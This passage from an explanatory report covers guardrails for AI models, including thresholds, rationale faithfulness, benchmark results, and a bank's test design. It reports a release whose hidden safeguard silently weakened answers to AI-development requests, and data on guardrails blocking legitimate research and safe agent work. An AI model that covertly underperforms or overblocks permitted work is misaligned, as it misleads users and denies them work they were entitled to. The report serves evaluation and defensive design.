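If missing a harmful request could be catastrophic, the deployer may want a threshold so low that the guardrail blocks even requests that are probably harmless and allows only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the band of probably harmless requests that are blocked a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and has since changed it more than once.

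The margin allows for ordinary errors, since a harmful request that scores a little too low still gets blocked. It also limits the damage from a weak attack, because someone who gets slightly past the guardrail reaches only the requests in the margin, which were probably harmless. Attacks that open up a whole class of harmful behaviour can still get through.

Scientists bear much of the burden of guardrails. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when its guardrails interfered with the test. On a separate test of agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks the model handled itself and 17.6% on tasks the guardrails diverted to an older model.

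A better classifier can work with a smaller margin. If harmful and harmless requests get clearly different scores, few harmless ones fall near the threshold. If the scores overlap heavily, widening the margin mostly blocks more legitimate users.

### Who should choose, and for whom

Engineers can measure how many misses and false alarms each threshold produces, but they shouldn't decide alone how many false alarms a miss is worth. At the bank, the compliance department should decide for investment advice, since it has to deal with the consequences of a bad tip. The fraud team should have a say wherever a false alarm could delay a fraud report. A vendor's default setting doesn't reflect either team's priorities.

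The bank will therefore want different thresholds for different categories. A fairly low threshold is reasonable for investment advice, because a customer who gets a fixed reply can call an adviser. For messages that mention gambling, a low threshold would also stop requests from customers who want to block betting sites, so the bank should set a higher one and accept more misses.

A children's service has more reason to set low thresholds for sexual content, because a miss can do serious harm and a false alarm usually means a child misses one answer. The threshold for self-harm is harder to set. A low one catches more children in danger, but if a flag leads to a block, the service may turn away a child who is asking for help. The service should keep the threshold low and respond to a flag with a supportive message and a helpline number.

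Thresholds are hard to set for a research tool because its users' everyday questions resemble dangerous ones. An average refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic is a poor guide for a service used only by chemists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model.

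Raising the threshold for everyone would help these researchers, but it would also help anyone pretending to be one. OpenAI instead checks who its users are and gives vetted security researchers and life-science organisations more permissive settings. It keeps monitoring them and still blocks the most dangerous requests. A smaller research service could do the same with university accounts, though it would have to pay for the identity checks and decide what to do about researchers without an institution to vouch for them.

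## What a guardrail can explain about its decisions

Whatever thresholds the bank chooses, its guardrail will sometimes block a message it should allow, and someone will ask why. Suppose a customer writes, "My $40 payment to a prediction market is still pending. Can you cancel it?" Blocking this message is a false alarm because the gambling category allows questions about payments already on the account.

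A keyword rule leaves a record of the rule and the words it matched, such as "prediction market". A linear probe gives only a number. A guard model gives a category and a score, such as gambling at 0.83 against a threshold of 0.70. A policy-reading model might write that the customer wants help with a payment to a betting account, and cite the clause that covers such payments.

The customer needs to know that the assistant took her message for a betting request and how to reach a person. A score of 0.83 doesn't help her, but the engineer needs it to reproduce the block, along with the exact message, the threshold, and the versions of the policy and the model. An auditor checking whether the bank applies its policy consistently needs these records for thousands of decisions, and some evidence that the explanations in them are true.

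### Readable, traceable and true

People who call a guardrail explainable may mean that they can read its policy, that they can trace a decision to a part of that policy, or that the stated reason is what caused the decision. Researchers call this last property faithfulness. The four kinds of check differ on all three:

| Check | Can people read the policy? | Can they trace the block to a part of it? | Did the stated reason cause the block? |
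|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Yes | Yes, to one rule | Yes |
| Guard model | Only the category descriptions | To a category | It gives no reason |
| Policy-reading model | Yes | To a clause, if the model cites one | Uncertain |
| Linear probe | Only the rules behind its training data | No | It gives no reason |

An explicit rule meets all three conditions. If the customer leaves out "prediction market", the keyword rule no longer blocks her message.

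With a few hundred rules, an engineer can still explain each block afterwards, but predicting how the rules will interact is much harder. Three hundred rules form 44,850 pairs. Suppose a customer includes a 16-digit payment reference that passes the Luhn test. The masking rule matches it as a card number and hides it from the model. The model then proposes a cancellation without the reference, and the schema check blocks the tool call because a required value is missing. Both rules worked as written, and the engineer can find the cause by replaying the request, but someone reviewing the two rules separately would probably not have foreseen the problem.

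For a guard model, the engineer can run experiments to check whether the words named in an explanation caused the decision. One test deletes those words and measures how far the score falls. Another keeps only those words and measures whether the score stays high. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If a message contains both "casino" and "bookmaker", and either word is enough for a block, an explanation that names only "casino" passes the second test and fails the first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the vendor names the test it used.

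### Whether written rationales match the verdicts

A policy-reading model's rationale can misstate the policy, although it looks like the best explanation of the four because it is in plain language and refers to the policy. In the *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. At the bank, the model could cite a ban on all gambling payments that isn't in the bank's policy.

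OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on the model's reasoning, because it wants developers to be able to study how the model reaches its classifications. Training the reasoning to look right might produce neater rationales that reveal less. OpenAI gives no figure for how often the reasoning departs from the policy, so the bank would have to check a sample. Ordinary software can at least check that any clause the model quotes exists in the policy.

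The guard model in *YuFeng-XGuard* outputs its verdict in the first token, then generates an explanation if the deployer wants one. This saves time, but the explanation can't have caused the verdict because it comes afterwards. It may still describe the real cause correctly.

Even when the rationale comes first, it can contradict the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where the rationale identified a harmful risk but the model labelled the content safe, and cases where the rationale supported a harmless reading but the model labelled the content unsafe. Training only on examples whose rationale applied the policy correctly and supported the verdict helped reduce both errors.

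They also used a model to score how consistent the policy, rationale and verdict were with one another. On users' messages, a standard preference-based training method scored higher than their own (9.65 against 9.36) but classified the messages slightly less accurately (F1 of 80.7% against 81.6%). An auditor therefore can't treat consistent rationales as proof that the decisions are correct.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard model that writes the strongest case that a message is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, then compares them and gives a label. Two people read its reasoning for 200 messages and found that the comparison agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. Some of the other 15% may be comparisons that reached no conclusion, since a similar share of the reasoning did not follow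 the required structure.

ARBITER also lists the phrases behind each "unsafe" label, and Islam and colleagues tested these phrases by deleting them. Deleting all the listed phrases lowered the model's average probability of "unsafe" from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. The phrases clearly mattered, but the researchers didn't compare this with deleting other phrases of similar length. They also tested only messages that ARBITER had correctly flagged, so the test can't show whether the explanations are as good for false alarms, which are the decisions customers complain about. The reasoning also slowed the check from 0.07 to 0.66 seconds per message.

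### Whether the rationale affects the verdict

A guardrail's rationale can agree with its verdict every time without influencing that verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents evidence that this happens in small guard models trained to reason before giving a verdict, such as GuardReasoner. Regenerating the model's reasoning several times and taking the majority verdict changed the outcome for only 5.08% of inputs. A probe of the model's activations measured about the same confidence of harm near the start of the reasoning as at the verdict. Training the same base model without reasoning gave almost the same F1, 81.42% compared with 81.35% with reasoning.

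The 5% figure is weak evidence by itself, because reasoning can determine the verdict and still reach the same one each time. The probe and the comparison without reasoning are more convincing. But Na tested models with at most 3 billion parameters on ordinary harmful-content benchmarks, where a verdict without reasoning is often good enough. In Alibaba's test with new shop rules, reasoning greatly improved Qwen3-8B's recall, so it can affect the verdict when a model has to apply an unfamiliar policy. Na also expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply, and accepts that an auditor may want a rationale even if it doesn't change the verdict.

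Legal decisions are closer to the bank's situation, because the model has to apply a named authority to the facts. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority the model was asked about, for example from the European Convention on Human Rights' article on private life to its article on torture. The models usually named the right authority when told to name one. In the test with these two articles, the swap changed the verdict in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model, while rewording the question changed it in 14% to 23%.

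The authority had some effect, though less than a reader of the rationales might assume. An unchanged verdict isn't always a fault, since two articles can lead to the same verdict for good reasons. The effect was smallest, at 0% to 22%, in a test that replaced only the name of a precedent. That is less surprising, since the surrounding text may have been enough to find the answer.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) makes this idea a requirement for systems that match patients to clinical trials. If a system rejects a patient because the trial accepts only stage IV cancer, it should accept her once she reaches stage IV. The bank can run a similar test on its gambling policy. If the model blocks a customer's message and cites the clause on paying into a betting account, the engineer can delete that clause and run the message again. If the model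 still blocks it, the clause wasn't the whole reason. The test takes one extra request per decision, which is practical for complaints and audit samples.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a more favourable view of rationales. It defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs, and finds that language models' explanations of their own behaviour do help. By this standard, a rationale is useful to the engineer if it lets her guess which other messages the model will block, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its decision.

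A deployer can avoid some of the uncertainty by asking only which policy led to a block. The guard model in *AdaGuard* gives a separate verdict for each policy in the request, so the deployer doesn't have to rely on a rationale to find out. In one mode, the model writes its reasoning only for policies it predicts will be difficult. An auditor would then find no explanation for a mistake on a policy that the model had misclassified as easy.

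### Checking a closed guardrail from outside

Many commercial guardrails return only a decision. Privacy rules may also prevent the deployer's staff from reading the messages, so they can't check the decisions by hand. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes a second model that receives the message and the guardrail's decision, and estimates whether the decision was right. This model is trained on labelled examples from other sources and needs no access to the guardrail's workings.

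The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used 13 public datasets of harmful content, attacks and ordinary requests. They held out one dataset at a time, so the second model always faced an unfamiliar kind of traffic. The three guardrails were open models that they treated as closed, and real commercial ones might behave differently. The simplest baseline is to trust every decision, which is right as often as the guardrail is. Here is how often the best version of the second model, which used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples, judged the decisions correctly:

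| Guardrail | Trusting every decision | Best second model |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% |

The gains are large, but much of the improvement could come from using a better classifier. Checking a yes-or-no guardrail's decision amounts to classifying the message again, and GPT-5.4 is a far larger model than Granite Guardian. A deployer who is allowed to send every message to GPT-5.4 might use it as the guardrail instead, if the cost and delay are acceptable.

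Smaller second models returned probabilities, which were good for ranking decisions. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the fifth of decisions that the best of these models scored highest were right about 37 percentage points more often than the fifth it scored lowest. But even the best-calibrated model's probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for choosing which decisions to accept and which to send to a stronger check, but advise against using it to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. The method did much worse when privacy rules kept even the second model from reading the text, so that the model had to work from a scrambled numerical representation.

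The method doesn't explain why a guardrail blocked a message. It could help the bank choose which blocks to review first.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately withheld even the fact that one of the model's guardrails had acted. The system card, a document on the model's safety, described a safeguard against requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. It had no visible fallback like the one for biology and cybersecurity. According to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the next day, Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but the safeguard would make the answer less effective without notifying the user. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity.

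Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It pointed out that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that the safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms.

Researchers objected to the hidden restriction within hours, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about the effect on scientists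 who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. According to Understanding AI, critics also feared that the restrictions, especially the secrecy, would hinder academic research.

Anthropic reversed the decision by the next day. It announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and that developers using Fable 5 through the API would receive a reason for each refusal. According to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said let it release the model quickly with "very few false positives". The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considered the restriction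 legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake.

### How much to reveal

Anthropic's argument about probing is sound but limited. Each visible block shows a person testing the guardrail that a request crossed the blocking threshold, and a score would show by how much. The developer may respond by widening the safety margin, so openness can also lead to honest users being blocked by mistake. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

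But a hidden safeguard does more harm than an open refusal to the people it affects by mistake. A researcher who is refused can use another model, while one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it or report it as the best the model can do. Other users can't rule out that a poor answer was deliberately weakened, even if only 0.03% of requests are affected. Users also can't report a false alarm they never notice, which makes the claim of very few false positives hard to check.

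Visible guardrails can also be strong. The people who attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers knew they were there, and few made much progress. Secrecy mainly saves a developer the time it takes to build something that strong. If a release is urgent and a missed request could be catastrophic, that may justify temporarily hiding how a safeguard detects requests, but hiding that it has acted is much harder to justify.

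The bank should tell a customer that the assistant blocked her message and name the category, but keep scores, thresholds and matching phrases for its engineers and auditors. It could publish the whole clause on gambling, since someone who gets around that rule gains only a betting tip. For attacks on the payment system, even naming the category might reveal too much, so the assistant could just say "I can't process this message, please contact us."

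### Appeals

A blocked customer needs a way to object, and it must be fast when a payment is pending. The bank can put a "this is a mistake" button under the fixed reply. Pressing it sends the conversation to a staff member who can cancel the payment. Staff should probably judge the message against the policy before reading the model's rationale, because a fluent but wrong rationale could sway them.

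Handling appeals would take little staff time at the bank's size. In the earlier example, the guardrail wrongly stopped 198 messages a day. If one in ten of those customers appealed and each appeal took three minutes, staff would spend about an hour a day on appeals. Each successful appeal also gives the engineer a labelled false alarm with a known cause: a missing exception in a rule, a badly worded clause or a threshold that is too low.

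Appeals are not a representative sample, though. About 178 of the 198 customers would give up or rephrase without telling anyone, and those who do appeal are likely to be more persistent and fluent. Customers also have no reason to appeal when the guardrail lets through the betting tip they asked for, so the bank has to look for misses itself.

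## Testing what guardrails miss and what they wrongly block

The bank can start looking for what its guardrail misses by reading published tests of it. The guardrail's scores vary widely with the prompts used, so it matters how the researchers chose those prompts.

### Familiar and new prompts

In November 2025, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. These are the shares of correct verdicts for five of the models:

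| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. The public set has 500 harmless prompts, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are harmless, so a model that lets nearly everything through will score much better on the public set even if it's equally bad at catching harm in both. This explains most of Llama Guard 3's drop. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. They also imply that Qwen3Guard did catch a much smaller share of the harmful new prompts, between 29% and 36%, compared with about 90% of the harmful public ones. With only 145 new prompts, each score has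 a margin of error of about eight points, far too small to explain that difference.

Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points, but its score was already low. It judged about half of the harmful prompts correctly and wrongly allowed 12.5%, which suggests that it returned no verdict the software could read for more than a third. In 11% of its responses, it answered the user's request instead of judging it. Deployers should treat a missing verdict as a block.

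Young suspects that the models had seen the public prompts, or close copies, during training. This is plausible, since some of the prompts date from 2022 and 2023, but he acknowledges that the study can't prove it. He also wrote the new prompts in different styles, ones he expected guard models to miss. Some of the labels are debatable too. One of his examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), and many deployers would want their assistant to answer it. New prompts in the same style as the public ones would test his explanation better. If accuracy on those stayed near 91%, memorisation would not be the main problem.

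*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, June 2026) reported a more extreme case. A small prompt-injection detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on 50 examples that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on 200 examples the researchers describe as unseen. They take this as evidence of memorisation, but the zero may mainly show that the detector was used for the wrong task, a mistake a deployer could also make. The 200 examples come from JailbreakBench, and the harmful half of that benchmark asks directly for harmful content, which a detector of injected instructions isn't built to flag. The examples may also not have been unseen, since JailbreakBench dates from 2024 and Young counts it as public.

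The researchers' own detector fell from an F1 of 92% to 71% on the same two sets. Since half of the 200 examples are harmful, a detector that flagged every example would have scored 67%.

### Risks that guardrails barely cover

A guardrail can also miss content because its developer never trained it on that kind of risk. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, built a test from more than 150 published policies in eight domains, including finance, law and education. (It has no connection with the guard model PolyGuard.) They extracted over 1,000 rules, had language models with little safety training write violations of each rule, and then had each violation rewritten as a harmless text on the same topic. They ran 19 guardrails on the resulting examples, of which there are more than 100,000. These are the shares of harmful examples that five of them caught:

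| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Education | Writing code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86% | 74% | 84% | 55% | 90% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 64% | 65% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 66% | 23% | 29% | 76% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 53% | 33% | 44% | 37% | 80% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Azure scored zero in finance because the finance rules concern fraud, insider trading and money laundering, and Microsoft's content filter doesn't look for those harms. A bank could buy the filter, see a good score on hate speech, and have no protection against any of them.

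Llama Guard 4 flagged 61% of the harmful finance examples. If half of the finance examples were harmful, its F1 of 58.5% means it also flagged about 47% of the harmless ones.

On the social media rules, the 19 guardrails had an average precision of 70% and an average recall of 48%. Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails tend to trade more misses for fewer false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was still high. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, a guardrail with these averages would catch 48 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 20 of the harmless ones. In real traffic, where harmful content is much rarer, most of its flags would be wrong.

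An average score also hides poor performance in neglected categories. On Instagram's rules, the guardrails averaged an F1 of 72% for hate speech and 27% for misrepresenting one's identity. *POLY-GUARD* is itself limited, because most of its policies come from Western institutions and language models wrote its examples. Its results also predate the guard models of 2026.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested whether guard models can name the category of risk as well as detect unsafe content. This matters if a deployer wants to answer a self-harm message with a helpline number and a gambling message with a fixed reply. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 examples from nine datasets, relabeled with 15 categories. Without further training, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 80% at detecting unsafe content and an average of 27% at naming the category.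 Llama Guard 3 8B scored 70% and 4%.

The category scores are low partly because each guard model learned its own list of categories. When the researchers trained Llama Guard 3 on GuardZoo, its category score rose to 69%. But it scored only 29% on two datasets kept out of the training, and the researchers' own design, which sends messages to specialised classifiers, scored about 31%. So the training taught the model to recognise categories much better in familiar sources than in new ones. Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated, but people decided only 12,327 of the labels. The other 20,133 were labels on which three language models agreed, and those models may share some mistakes.

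### Gaps between languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used sentences that native speakers had written or checked to compare five open systems in 11 languages. Some of the sentences express hatred without slurs or insults. Others are harmless but share words with hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark in order to object to it. Here are the results for two guard models in six of the languages:

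| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 26% | 1% | 61% |
| Spanish | 9% | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| German | 16% | 31% | 6% | 65% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 23% | 6% | 61% |
| Arabic | 63% | 29% | 16% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77% | 20% | 40% | 57% |

Both models flag the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi because they recognise less of everything in that language, so their low false-alarm rate does not mean they serve Hindi speakers best.

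Using a larger guardrail model helped much less in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each model ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average across nine languages rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version, but the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi.

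These models are built to judge requests to a chatbot, but the researchers tested them on hate speech, so the percentages are a poor estimate of errors in a chatbot. The differences between languages are still a warning. Astroware found a similar problem in early tests for *HaloGuard 1.0*, where a classifier trained on English missed far more harmful prompts when they were translated. Adding translations of only the harmful examples to the training data then made the classifier flag harmless text. It learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. *AfriGuard* (2026) also finds that guardrails do better on English than on African languages.

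Protection isn't always weaker outside English, at least when it comes from the main model's own refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests those refusals rather than separate guardrails, despite its title, and finds that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

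Policy-reading models can also behave differently across languages. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026), a Mozilla.ai post, describes tests of guardrails on answers to refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails gave different scores for the English and Farsi versions of the same policy. They also often approved claims they could not verify, such as that an aid organisation exists. A bank's guardrail has the same limitation if it has to judge a quoted interest rate from the text alone.

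### Long documents and conversations

Most tests use short messages, but a customer may paste a whole contract into the chat. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful and harmless texts inside neutral Wikipedia passages of different lengths. They tested 15 guardrail configurations, and recall fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest texts. These are the shares of harmful texts that six of them caught:

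| Guardrail | About 250 words | About 4,000 words | About 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 83% | 70% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

To find the cause, the researchers also repeated the harmful text to fill the same lengths. Average recall fell only from 85% to 68%, compared with a drop from 76% to 25% with neutral passages. Length alone therefore lowers recall somewhat, but most of the loss occurs because the harmful part is a small share of the text.

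Checking a long text in pieces, with settings matched to the length, improved the average result of six guardrails by 22% across five tests. But false alarms add up across pieces, as they do across policy categories. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 27% of harmless documents with 32 pieces.

Sometimes a guardrail never receives the text it should judge. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guardrail that had to check whether answers matched a retrieved passage, but read only the first 256 tokens of its input. The passage came first, so the limit cut off the question and answer in over 60% of medium-length inputs and in all inputs over 1,000 tokens. A deployer can find this fault by reading the configuration.

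There is less evidence on long conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that many evaluations still test single messages, even though the relevant context builds up over a session. More context can help a guardrail. In *POLY-GUARD*, most guardrails did better on conversations about code and cybersecurity than on single requests, with an average F1 gain of more than 5%. *Defensive M2S* describes a guard model trained on compressed conversations. It caught 98% of attacks in a small set of long conversations but was less consistent on a larger set.

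*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tests main models in conversations of up to 101 turns and finds that they give fewer safe answers as a user persists. The study used Llama Guard 4 to classify the answers, but Chen and colleagues' results raise doubts about its reliability on long inputs. If it missed unsafe answers, the true decline could be steeper.

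### Actions by agents

An agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by posting a news summary without verifying it. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect such failures in 1,000 records of agents at work. Each record contains the user's requests, the agent's replies, and its tool calls and their results, with an average of nine turns and about 4,000 tokens. Language models generated the records, 497 of which are labelled unsafe, and five people reviewed the labels.

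| Model | Unsafe records caught | Safe records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.4% | about 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | about 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 31% | about 17% |
| AgentDoG, trained on agent records | 89% | about 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | about 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | about 18% |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report. Qwen3Guard is one of the better guard models on ordinary prompts, but here it caught only 2 of the 497 unsafe records. AgentDoG catches most failures, but it also stops 60% of safe work, which makes it unusable for a bank. Current models probably do better than GPT-5.4.

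Training a guard model for one kind of task doesn't seem to make it good at another. According to *UniGuard* (2026), a version of AgentDoG was the strongest specialised guard model on these records but weaker at applying written policies, while a model built to apply written policies failed on the records.

A good score on finished records doesn't show that a model can stop a bad action in time. *ToolSafe* (2026) distinguishes judging a complete record from checking each tool call before it runs, and notes that some of the more thorough checkers are too slow to check calls before they run.

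### Harmless requests that look dangerous

XSTest measures how often a guard model wrongly flags harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Recent guard models do well on it. Islam and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.8% for ARBITER, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a faster successor. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the difference is two prompts. On another test, WildJailbreak, the successor's false-positive rate was 9%.

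A similar test, NotInject, contains harmless prompts with words that often appear in prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) breaks down the results by the number of these words. IBM's Granite model flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard rose from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4 from 0% to 2.7%. This suggests that these models still react to individual words to some extent.

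Google's ShieldGemma had no false alarms on NotInject, yet *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, singles out the ShieldGemma family for blocking large amounts of safe content. Differences in the instructions given to the models may partly explain this. When Young gave the smallest ShieldGemma the same prompts with seven different sets of instructions, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%. The tests also cover different content. Whatever the cause, a deployer can't assume that a false-alarm rate from one test will apply elsewhere.

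### What no program can enforce perfectly

Some errors are unavoidable for mathematical reasons. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (November 2026) showed that if a language model can produce every finite text, a guardrail can check its outputs without misses or false alarms if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable when some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks it.

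If such an algorithm exists, the guardrail can run it, which proves one direction. For the other direction, assume that someone has a perfect guardrail. To classify any text, a program can search through all prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that makes the model produce that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text. The program then runs the guardrail, whose classification is correct by assumption. A perfect guardrail would therefore provide the algorithm, so if no such algorithm exists, no guardrail can be perfect. In that case, every guardrail must also be wrong about infinitely many texts, because a programmer could correct a finite number of mistakes with a list.

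A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and allows every true one is undecidable. A policy that forbids all programs that would delete a customer's records is also undecidable. A program might delete them only after finishing some other calculation, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a calculation will finish.

Several useful policies can be enforced exactly:

- A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, because software only has to search for them.
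- A ban on harmful programs is decidable if every program must stop within a known number of steps, since the guardrail can run it and see.
- A ban on specified actions is exactly enforceable if a monitor sees every action and can stop it. The monitor doesn't need to predict whether a program will delete records. It waits until the program tries.

The last case supports the bank's use of permission rules on tool calls. Amer and colleagues also favour controlling an agent's actions over screening the text that requests them.

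The theorem doesn't show how often a guardrail errs in practice, because the infinitely many texts the guardrail gets wrong may be ones that no customer ever sees. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite set of texts makes up 99.9% of what the model writes. A guardrail that allowed only the permitted texts in that set would miss nothing and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs. Such a guardrail always exists, but there is no general method for building one. Real models also have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite and a perfect guardrail is possible in principle.

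So a vendor can't use the theorem to excuse a 50% miss rate, and a regulator shouldn't demand that a system never produce content defined by its meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues suggest that such a requirement should instead state a tolerated error rate for a specified use and attacker.

### Testing a deployer's own guardrail

None of the published tests covers the bank's ban on investment advice or its gambling policy, so the bank has to write its own test. The cases should be new and private, because public ones may end up in a guard model's training data. The bank should also pair each forbidden message with a similar but harmless one. For example, "Which team should I back on Saturday?" breaks the gambling policy, while "Which team did I back on Saturday? The payment looks wrong" is allowed. If the guardrail flags both, it is reacting to the topic rather than to what the customer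 is asking for.

Native speakers should write the cases in each language, as in the hate speech test. The cases should include long documents, full conversations and proposed tool calls. The bank should run them all through the complete application, with the real instructions, length limits and threshold. It should count missing verdicts separately.

The bank also needs to use different cases for choosing settings and for the final measurement. Neves and colleagues raised their detector's F1 from 77% to 92% by moving its threshold from 0.5 to 0.65, but they measured the gain on the same 50 examples they had used to choose it. If the bank trains a classifier on data from several sources, it can hold out one whole source at a time for testing, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) recommends. Splitting each source between training and testing makes the test too easy.

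Near-twins are deliberately hard, so the false-alarm rate on them will be higher than the rate customers experience. To estimate the rate for customers, the bank should have staff label a random sample of ordinary messages.

Test reports should break down results by category and language, with the number of cases next to each figure. Small samples can make a ranking of languages misleading. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a guardrail has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language will show an average gap of nine points between the best and worst languages by chance alone. Reliably detecting that one language's error rate is ten points higher than the others' takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800.

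A perfect result needs the same caution. Suppose the guardrail catches all 300 forbidden messages in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. With the usual 95% confidence, the bank can therefore conclude only that the miss rate is below about 1%. The limit depends on the number of cases:

| Forbidden cases, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
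|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

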